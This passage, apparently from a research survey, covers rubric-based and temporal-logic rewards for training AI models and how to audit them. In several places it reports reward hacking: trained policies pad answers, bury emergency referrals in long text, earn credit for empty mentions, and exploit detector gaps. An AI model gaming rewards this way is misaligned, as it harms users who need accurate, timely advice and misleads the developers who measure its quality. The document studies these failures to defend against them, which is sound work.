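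Training can also erode a quality that the rubric rewards when other criteria carry more weight. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions, including instruction following and communication style. The total reward rose throughout training, while the score for communication style stagnated. Conciseness scores fell steadily, even though conciseness criteria made up a third of the weight for style. The policy was adding irrelevant or repetitive material that satisfied criteria in the more heavily weighted dimensions.

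Their first remedy weights every dimension equally. For each prompt, it converts each dimension's scores to standard deviations above or below the average for the group of answers, then averages across dimensions. Suppose instruction following has 80% of the weight and style 20%. One answer scores 0.8 and 0.2, and another scores 0.7 and 0.5. The weighted sum is higher for the first, at 0.68 to 0.66. If these are the only two answers in the group, each is one standard deviation above average in one dimension and one below in the other, so they tie. The policy can no longer gain by trading a large loss in style for a small gain in instruction following.

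This raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 67.4% to 72.5% and GPQA-Diamond accuracy from 40.7% to 49.7%, averaged over the last third of training. The gain on HealthBench was only 1.9 points, and the medical rubrics were already the most balanced. Averaging the dimensions without first converting their scores to standard deviations lowered the Arena-Hard win rate to 64.8%, because a dimension with widely spread scores then dominated the others.

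A typical prompt's rubric covered only some of the five dimensions, and equal weights can't restore the missing ones. To fill these gaps, Xia and colleagues added the score of a single reward model trained on preferences. They first used regression to remove the part of that score that the rubric dimensions already predict, so the policy doesn't receive the same reward twice. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard.

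| Reward | Best checkpoint (%) | Mean over the last third of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Rubric, weighted sum | 70.8 | 67.4 |
| Rubric, balanced dimensions | 74.3 | 72.5 |
| Single reward model | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Rubric sum plus single reward model | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Balanced rubric plus what it doesn't predict of the single model's score | 81.2 | 79.6 |

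The single reward model beat the ordinary rubric by almost ten points and fell only about 1 point from its peak, compared with 3.4 for the rubric. This is a strong result for the critics because it compares the two kinds of reward on the same prompts with the same policy. However, it covers only chat, where good preference models are available. Arena-Hard also uses general requests, on which a single reward model did well in Viswanathan and colleagues' experiment too. The two rewards relied on different judging models, so a better judge may explain some of the lead.

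Combining the rubric and the preference model worked better than using either reward alone, which suggests that the preference model rewarded qualities missing from the rubric. However, the preference model's score doesn't show which qualities those are. Someone who suspected that answers were getting too long could measure length under either reward, but the rubric's scores by dimension pointed to the problem even if no one suspected it.

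Temporal rules have the same kind of specification gap, because listing every way a robot could ruin a task is as hard as listing every way a medical answer could go wrong. The balancing method has no obvious use in a rule that gives one reward at the end, because there are no weights to balance.

### What a weighted sum rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* locates much of the problem in the formula. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight, and W the total weight. With positive weights only, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

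E[R] = Σ wᵢpᵢ / W,

so a small increase in pᵢ raises the reward at the rate wᵢ/W. That rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on whether the answer meets any of the others. If "sends the patient to emergency care" and "reminds the patient to drink water" have equal weights, they earn the same. The reminder is much easier to learn, so the policy can earn more by adding reminders than by improving its medical decisions.

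Now put the criteria into groups and give a group's total weight W_g only when all its criteria hold. The reward contains a product of verdicts for each group. If the verdicts are independent, the rate for criterion i becomes

(W_g/W) × the product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in the group.

In a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria, each has a rate of 0.1 under the weighted sum. Suppose three of them form a group, and the policy gets the emergency decision right 20% of the time, the reminder to drink 50%, and the advice to book a follow-up 90%. The rates become 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.135 for the decision, 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054 for the reminder, and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 for the follow-up. A small improvement in the decision then raises the reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement in the follow-up advice. Within a group, the least reliable criterion always has the highest rate.

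Multiplying the scores can also make rewards too sparse. If the policy met each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, it would rarely receive any reward to learn from.

To test the weighted sum, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

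In one case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury the referral in text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before saying to call the emergency number.

The next experiments changed one thing at a time. Each trained result in the table is an average over three runs.

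| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria as one list, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure clauses) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

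Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria barely changed appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Having the judge read the whole list and give one score recovered 10.7.

For the critics, the last figure is evidence against the explicit formula. When the researchers dropped the formula and let the judge combine the criteria itself, the policy did at least as well as with groups. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that an overall score worked better than a weighted sum. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the overall score reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

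The defenders argue that the experiment did not test a single reward model trained on preferences, because the judge that gave the overall score still read the written criteria. The criteria also made the diagnosis possible, because researchers could keep them fixed and change only the formula, which a single reward model does not have as a separate part.

In the grouped version, the judge read each group with an instruction that all its criteria must hold, and returned one verdict. No program multiplied separate verdicts, although the derivation suggests that one did. The judge therefore had to assess a compound criterion, the task on which the verifiers of Mahmoud and colleagues most often made mistakes. A version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for each group also reached 36.3, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not claim that strict conjunction is better. The results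 are evidence against scoring each criterion alone and adding up the points, but they don't show that strict conjunction is the best replacement.

ProRubric, the paper's own method, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro before training to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a clause naming a failure, such as a delay in urgent care, that cancels the reward for the whole group. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points. Rewards still add up across groups, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

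About 60% of the loss remained even with the best of these rewards, so a specification gap may account for part of it. In another test, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person. This raised appropriateness to 34.2 under the weighted sum, nearly as much as regrouping did, and to 43.1 under ProRubric. The new criterion closely matches what the physician criteria measure, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation alongside the one based on the formula.

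The size of the loss also depends on which model judges the responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1). When scored by another judge, from the same family as the training verifier, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 under the weighted sum, and using one overall score instead recovered nearly all of that loss.

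The medical result also does not hold in every domain. On a broader test of appropriateness, training with a weighted sum lowered the score by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, changing only how the judge scored the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The science rubrics mostly require derivations, so the policy got no reward for merely naming an item.

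### Editing answers to find the weakness first

A test before training could have revealed part of the medical problem. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate a policy's shortcuts, and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups | One overall score | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
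| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The weighted sum added 7.3 points for an empty mention and deducted nothing for a dangerous test. The judge that gave one overall score penalised the test heavily although no criterion forbade it, and a single reward model might do the same. Deleting the key advice lowered the score very little under all four rewards. Under the weighted sum, an answer could lose its most important sentence and more than make up the loss by mentioning one more item.

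This test works equally well on a single reward model, since it needs only an edited answer and a score. A poor result is easier to act on with a rubric, because the verdicts show which criterion the empty mention satisfied.

A reward machine that gives one reward at the end doesn't let one event make up for another. But a temporal rule can still allow this if its designer adds up separate scores, as Elkoussy and Perez do for tool calls. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Lv and colleagues (2026) bring rubrics closer to a reward machine by marking some criteria as prerequisites for others and suppressing credit for a criterion when its prerequisite is unmet.

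### Hiding criteria during training

An easier fix is to leave the rubric unchanged but stop the policy from relying on any one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Throughout training, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, graded answers to separate benchmark questions. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% with the stronger judge around step 240. Its score from that judge then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing to 72%. In science, the score from the stronger judge fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

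Removing about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The share of criteria that only the training judge credited fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. In medicine, the best score during training was nearly the same with or without the removal, so removing criteria mainly slowed the later decline. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Removing half the medical criteria made no difference for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and removing 60% for the larger policy did slightly worse than removing none.

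Dropout removes criteria at random, which doesn't change the average direction of training but adds noise. The variance of that noise is proportional to Σ w²δ², where w is a criterion's weight and δ is how far the answer's verdict on that criterion lies from the group's average. Suppose one answer is 1 above the average on a single criterion with weight 4, and another is 1 above the average on four criteria with weight 1 each. Both lead by 4 points in total, but the sum is 16 for the first answer and 4 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

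Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick while another is absent. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the stronger judge's scores in both domains and at every model size. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group, ended at 27.0% in medicine, below the run with no repair.

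Xia and colleagues compared dropout with their method of balancing dimensions. On chat prompts, 50% dropout raised the late Arena-Hard average to 69.5%, compared with 72.5% for balancing. The two methods performed about equally in medicine.

Dropout doesn't transfer easily to temporal rules. A weighted sum still roughly measures quality with half its terms missing, but removing one part of a temporal rule can change which behavior earns the reward. If a program removed *red* from the box rule for one step, the robot would earn the reward for lifting only the green box. If it removed □¬*dropped*, the robot could drop a box without penalty. A designer could try dropout on a machine that gives separate rewards for independent subgoals, but no result here shows that it would help. For a single reward model, the nearest equivalent is an ensemble, which requires several trained models instead of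 one rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor, described by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for gaps before a policy can find them. It starts from a rubric that a language model has written, then repeats an attack and a repair:

1. An attacker, also a language model, writes an answer that should earn full marks despite a serious defect.
2. The verifier checks that the answer does earn full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
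3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name of the capital, and the revised one also checks the location. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

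The researchers then tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two recorded answers a higher score. Accuracy averaged 77.1% over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote without revision. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. The average rubric on one benchmark grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so length doesn't explain the improvement.

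Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models and five measures. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competing rubrics. RubricArmor led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which is indirect evidence that its policies relied less on padding. Yang and colleagues did not track a stronger judge's score during training, so the experiment doesn't measure how much reward hacking remained. The method also relies on a language model to confirm each defect, and a mistaken confirmation can add a bad criterion to the rubric.

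This repair should be the easiest of those tested on rubrics to adapt to temporal rules. An attacker would look for a trace that earns the full reward but fails the task, such as one in which the robot drops the green box just after lifting it. The repair would add a machine state that requires the robot to set the box down before it earns the reward. If the detector missed a fall, the repair would instead add training examples for *dropped*. The same search could find high-scoring bad runs for a single reward model, but every repair would require retraining the whole model and checking that its other scores hadn't changed for the worse.

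## Whether people can audit and test the parts

The defenders say that an engineer can read the rule and test each detector separately. This looks easy with the box machine, which has only four states, but researchers have rarely tested the claim. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable or transparent. None of them tested whether anyone other than its own authors could interpret a specification.

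### Finding the bad run that a rule allows

Siu and colleagues then ran such a test with 62 people, using signal temporal logic. This version replaces propositions with conditions on numbers, such as a distance staying below a limit, and attaches time intervals to "always" and "eventually". Participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game, with a rule that constrained the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it. An auditor of a reward rule has to answer almost the same question, whether a run could earn the full reward and still be one nobody wants.

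Participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half the rules in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were right more than half the time about valid rules but less than half the time about rules that allowed a loss, which matter most in a safety audit. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking a rule once they found one winning plan.

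The rules appeared as raw formulas, indented English translations, or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, and neither did the length or nesting of the rule.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves familiar with formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This weakly supports the stronger relocation objection, that formal notation makes a system seem more reliable than it is. The support is weak because the group was small and nobody judged an opaque score for comparison.

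*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, tested whether people judge rules better when they work through examples. Fifty-five adults each judged ten rules as valid or invalid in a simpler grid game. One group only read the rules. The other groups had to draw routes that obeyed each rule, either three winning routes before calling it valid or one losing route before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the rule.

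| Condition | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62 | 20 |
| Drawing routes | 66 | 36 |
| Drawing routes, with checks by a program | 67 | 40 |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant. With about 15 people per group in the analysis, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The five-point difference between the top and bottom rows is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16. The overall average of 65% isn't evidence of progress since the earlier study, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three.

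The routes participants drew show where their reasoning went wrong. When a rule was invalid, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to produce good runs, but no number of good runs can show that a rule excludes every bad one. One participant instead imagined that the robot wanted to be caught and checked whether the rule would allow it. The attacker in *Rubric Armor* searches for failures in the same way. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people whose jobs involve finding edge cases, such as lawyers and forensic accountants.

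These results may understate how well an engineer would do with a reward machine. The rules had between 17 and 97 symbols, while the box formula has nine, and a proposition called *dropped* is easier to follow than an inequality. Participants also had only one session, and none of them saw a state diagram. Still, both studies used simple games with a clear definition of winning, and Hurley and colleagues argue that people are unlikely to do better on harder tasks.

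### Misreading and miswriting the operators

Some of these failures may start with the operators themselves. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist introduce linear temporal logic with a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English, and translated English into formulas. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, except that the column for judging traces counts only errors the researchers linked to a specific misconception.

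| Group | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 12 | 23 | 47 |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 3 | 15 | 28 |
| 11 students in a later course, thinking aloud | 14 | 24 | 47 |

Writing a formula was the hardest task for every group, and it is where a designer creates a specification gap. The most common mistake was leaving out "always". In the box task, someone might write ¬*dropped* instead of □¬*dropped*. The shorter formula forbids a fall only at the first step, so a robot could drop a box at any later step and still earn the reward. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students misunderstood "until", thinking that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened.

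Another common mistake was to add an extra operator. Someone asked to express that a red light stays on until it goes off might write □*red* U ¬*red*. The part before U requires the light to stay on forever, so it can never go off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but under the usual definition a light that is off at the start satisfies it, because there is no earlier moment at which □*red* has to hold. The faulty "until" formula in *RT-NeuS* contained a similar mistake.

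Novices' mistakes also tend to make rules too weak. *Right or Wrong* (2024) analysed formulas that novices submitted for exercises. About 15% of the submissions in temporal logic were too permissive but not too strict, compared with around 7% in simpler logics. A reward based on an overly permissive formula rewards runs that should fail. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to finite traces, the kind that reward machines usually read, and found mistakes even among experts.

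Training might reduce these errors, but the evidence is limited. Siu and colleagues cite earlier experiments on another formal language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor built around the known misconceptions, including the belief that "x until y" requires x to become false once y is true. *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when its temporal formula is true, but it doesn't report whether players learn to read formulas.

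### Asking people about runs instead of formulas

An explicit rule can be useful even to someone who can't read it, because a program can search it exactly. In Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, the user never has to write a formula or judge one. The method works as follows:

1. The user labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
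2. A program lists every formula up to a size limit that agrees with those labels, and takes one of the smallest as its current hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a trace on which the two disagree.
4. The user labels that trace. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, along with every other formula that disagrees with the label.
5. The program repeats the comparison until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from its hypothesis.

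In one example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point the program's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come later, so the program shows the user a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the trace, which rules out the hypothesis. For the box task, a similar query could show a run in which the robot lifts the red box, lifts the green box and then drops the green one. The user's answer would settle whether the rule should forbid a late drop, which Hurley and colleagues' participants might not have thought to look for.

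Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated user who always answered correctly. When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was allowed, and 12.5 when the sequence had to be possible in a given environment. The largest searches covered up to 5.1 million formulas. A few labels can be enough because each can eliminate a large share of the candidates. For example, twenty answers that each halved the list would reduce 5.1 million formulas to about five.

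The box formula has size eight by Roy and Huang's count, and their largest target had size seven. They also set the program's size limit only one above the target's true size. In one run, raising the limit to nine produced 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. This method would soon become impractical for longer rules.

Real users will also make mistakes, and one wrong label permanently removes the intended formula from the list. If a user labels each trace correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct labels is 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44, so more than half the sessions would lose the intended formula. Users can also give hints, such as "something required is missing", and correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%. When the program used wrong hints to restrict its search, it found the intended formula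 in only 54% to 74% of runs. Wrong hints were harmless when they affected only the order in which it compared formulas.

The method also takes the propositions as given. If the user judges a video, detectors have to convert it into a trace before the program can use the label. If they miss a fall, the user's "unacceptable" label would apply to a trace that contains no fall, and the program would learn that some other feature of the run was forbidden.

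Roy and Huang's results also show why random testing can miss a bad rule. Another version of the method needed fewer labels because it compared only three rival formulas at a time and stopped when none of them led to a query. It ended with a wrong formula in 135 environment runs. Random tests caught 3 of these with up to 60 traces each, and 21 with up to 300. The wrong formulas that the tests missed disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of random traces. But a policy trained on one of those formulas wouldn't behave randomly. If the disagreement let it earn the reward sooner, training would lead it to produce those traces.

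*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes AutoSpec, a program that changes the rule without consulting a person. AutoSpec works on a graph in which each edge is a small task, such as reaching one region while staying out of another. If the agent's learned policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines the recorded attempts. It may then shrink the target region, enlarge the forbidden one, add a waypoint or look for another path. In a nine-room building, for example, the intermediate goal included a spot the agent couldn't escape, so AutoSpec removed that spot from the goal.

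Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies a rule refined by AutoSpec also satisfies the original. Refinement therefore can't introduce a loophole, but AutoSpec doesn't check for existing ones. If the original rule allowed a late drop, the refined rule could allow it too. AutoSpec also can't relax a rule that is too strict, because the refined rule never accepts a run that the original rejects. Some refinements narrow the set of states that count as having reached a goal, and the proposition can keep its old name, so an auditor would have to read the new definitions as well as the new graph.

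### How many examples a detector test needs

None of these tools shows whether a box has really fallen when the *dropped* detector reports a fall. To test that, an engineer needs examples with known answers, which can be used to measure the detector's true-positive rate (the share of real falls it reports) and false-positive rate (the share of other moments it wrongly reports as falls). If it reports 188 of 200 real falls, its true-positive rate is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 97%. This test needs many real falls, which may be rare in ordinary footage. Engineers can stage more, but staged falls may look different from the falls a trained policy causes.

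Examples for testing false positives are easier to collect, but false positives are harder to rule out. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 300, that chance is about 0.049, so an engineer who sees no errors in 300 negatives can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n negatives with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. Roy and Huang use the same reasoning to bound how often a learned formula is wrong.

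A limit of 1% is too high for a long episode, because the earlier calculation gave an 87% chance of at least one false report in 200 steps at that rate. The next table shows the limit needed to keep that chance below a chosen maximum, assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

| Acceptable chance of a false report in 200 steps | Highest error rate per step | Error-free negatives needed | Error-free episodes needed instead |
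|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35% | 860 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.11% | 2,700 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.026% | 11,700 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.005% | 59,600 | 299 |

A test that allows one error needs more negatives, about 18,500 for the 5% row. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds per label, and at that speed 11,700 labels would take 10 to 16 hours. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If the labeller is wrong about 1% of the frames, about 117 correct verdicts will look like detector errors, and someone will have to check them again. People might still disagree about a proposition such as "harmed" after a second look.

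The last column of the table counts whole episodes in which the event never happened. Fifty-nine episodes of 200 steps contain 11,800 frames, almost the same as the 11,700 negatives in the third column. Testing by episode doesn't require errors within an episode to be independent, and they rarely are when neighbouring frames look alike. For the same reason, 11,700 frames from a handful of videos provide fewer than 11,700 independent tests.

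The episode test works equally well for a single success model. If the model reports no false successes on 59 failed episodes, its false-success rate on such episodes is below 5% with 95% confidence. Testing the parts separately therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed to certify the whole reward, but it does show the engineer which detector to retrain when the episode test fails. She can also reuse the detector's results with another rule if the new task produces similar scenes.

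These guarantees lapse when a policy starts to produce different scenes, because the calculation assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the moments the detector will judge. Suppose the *dropped* detector has an error rate of 0.026% on the test footage, and training the policy makes the scenes it misreads ten times as common. The error rate rises to 0.26%, and the chance of a false report in 200 steps rises from 5% to about 40%. The detector hasn't changed, so it would still score as well as before on the old test footage.

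The engineer can repeat the test on traces from the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did when they collected new comparisons during training. She can save effort by checking only the runs that earned the reward, because false successes among them are what a policy would exploit. If a random sample of 59 such runs contains no false successes, she can again be 95% confident that they make up less than 5% of the rewarded runs. The result applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so she has to repeat the check as training continues.

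### How developers check single reward models

Developers of language models usually test a single reward model on recorded answers by counting how often it prefers the better one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the model one good answer and three worse ones for most prompts. It uses new prompts from people, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first RewardBench.

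Malik and colleagues found that *RewardBench 2* scores closely tracked how well a reward model selected the best of several sampled answers, but predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still train a policy poorly if the two were built from different base models. Viswanathan and colleagues' comparison of checklists with ArmoRM showed a similar mismatch between scores and training results for the first RewardBench.

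Detector accuracy also may not predict how well a policy performs. One of Parac and Ardon's policies nearly always succeeded despite a very inaccurate window detector. Neither kind of test can replace measuring what the trained policy does.

Researchers use interpretability methods to find out what a single reward model responds to. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the simulator, but also that the maps often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter, so the method needs care. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models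 trained for similar purposes ranked the answers quite differently, and the wording of the question affected the scores.

These methods can reveal a fault nobody had thought to name, such as a preference for common words. A detector has a name, so the engineer knows what to test it for, but she may not notice that it also responds to something else. She can also apply saliency maps to a detector, and she can test either design with edited inputs, as in the tests on medical rubrics.

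No published study appears to have compared people who read a temporal rule with people who inspect a learned reward model. Siu and colleagues and Hurley and colleagues show that reading a rule is unreliable, but people might do even worse with a single score and a folder of videos. A fair experiment would plant the same faults in both designs, such as a reward for a late drop and a blind spot behind the red box. Both groups would get the same videos and equal time, and the researchers would count the faults each group found. If scores varied as much as in Hurley and colleagues' study, about 36 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.
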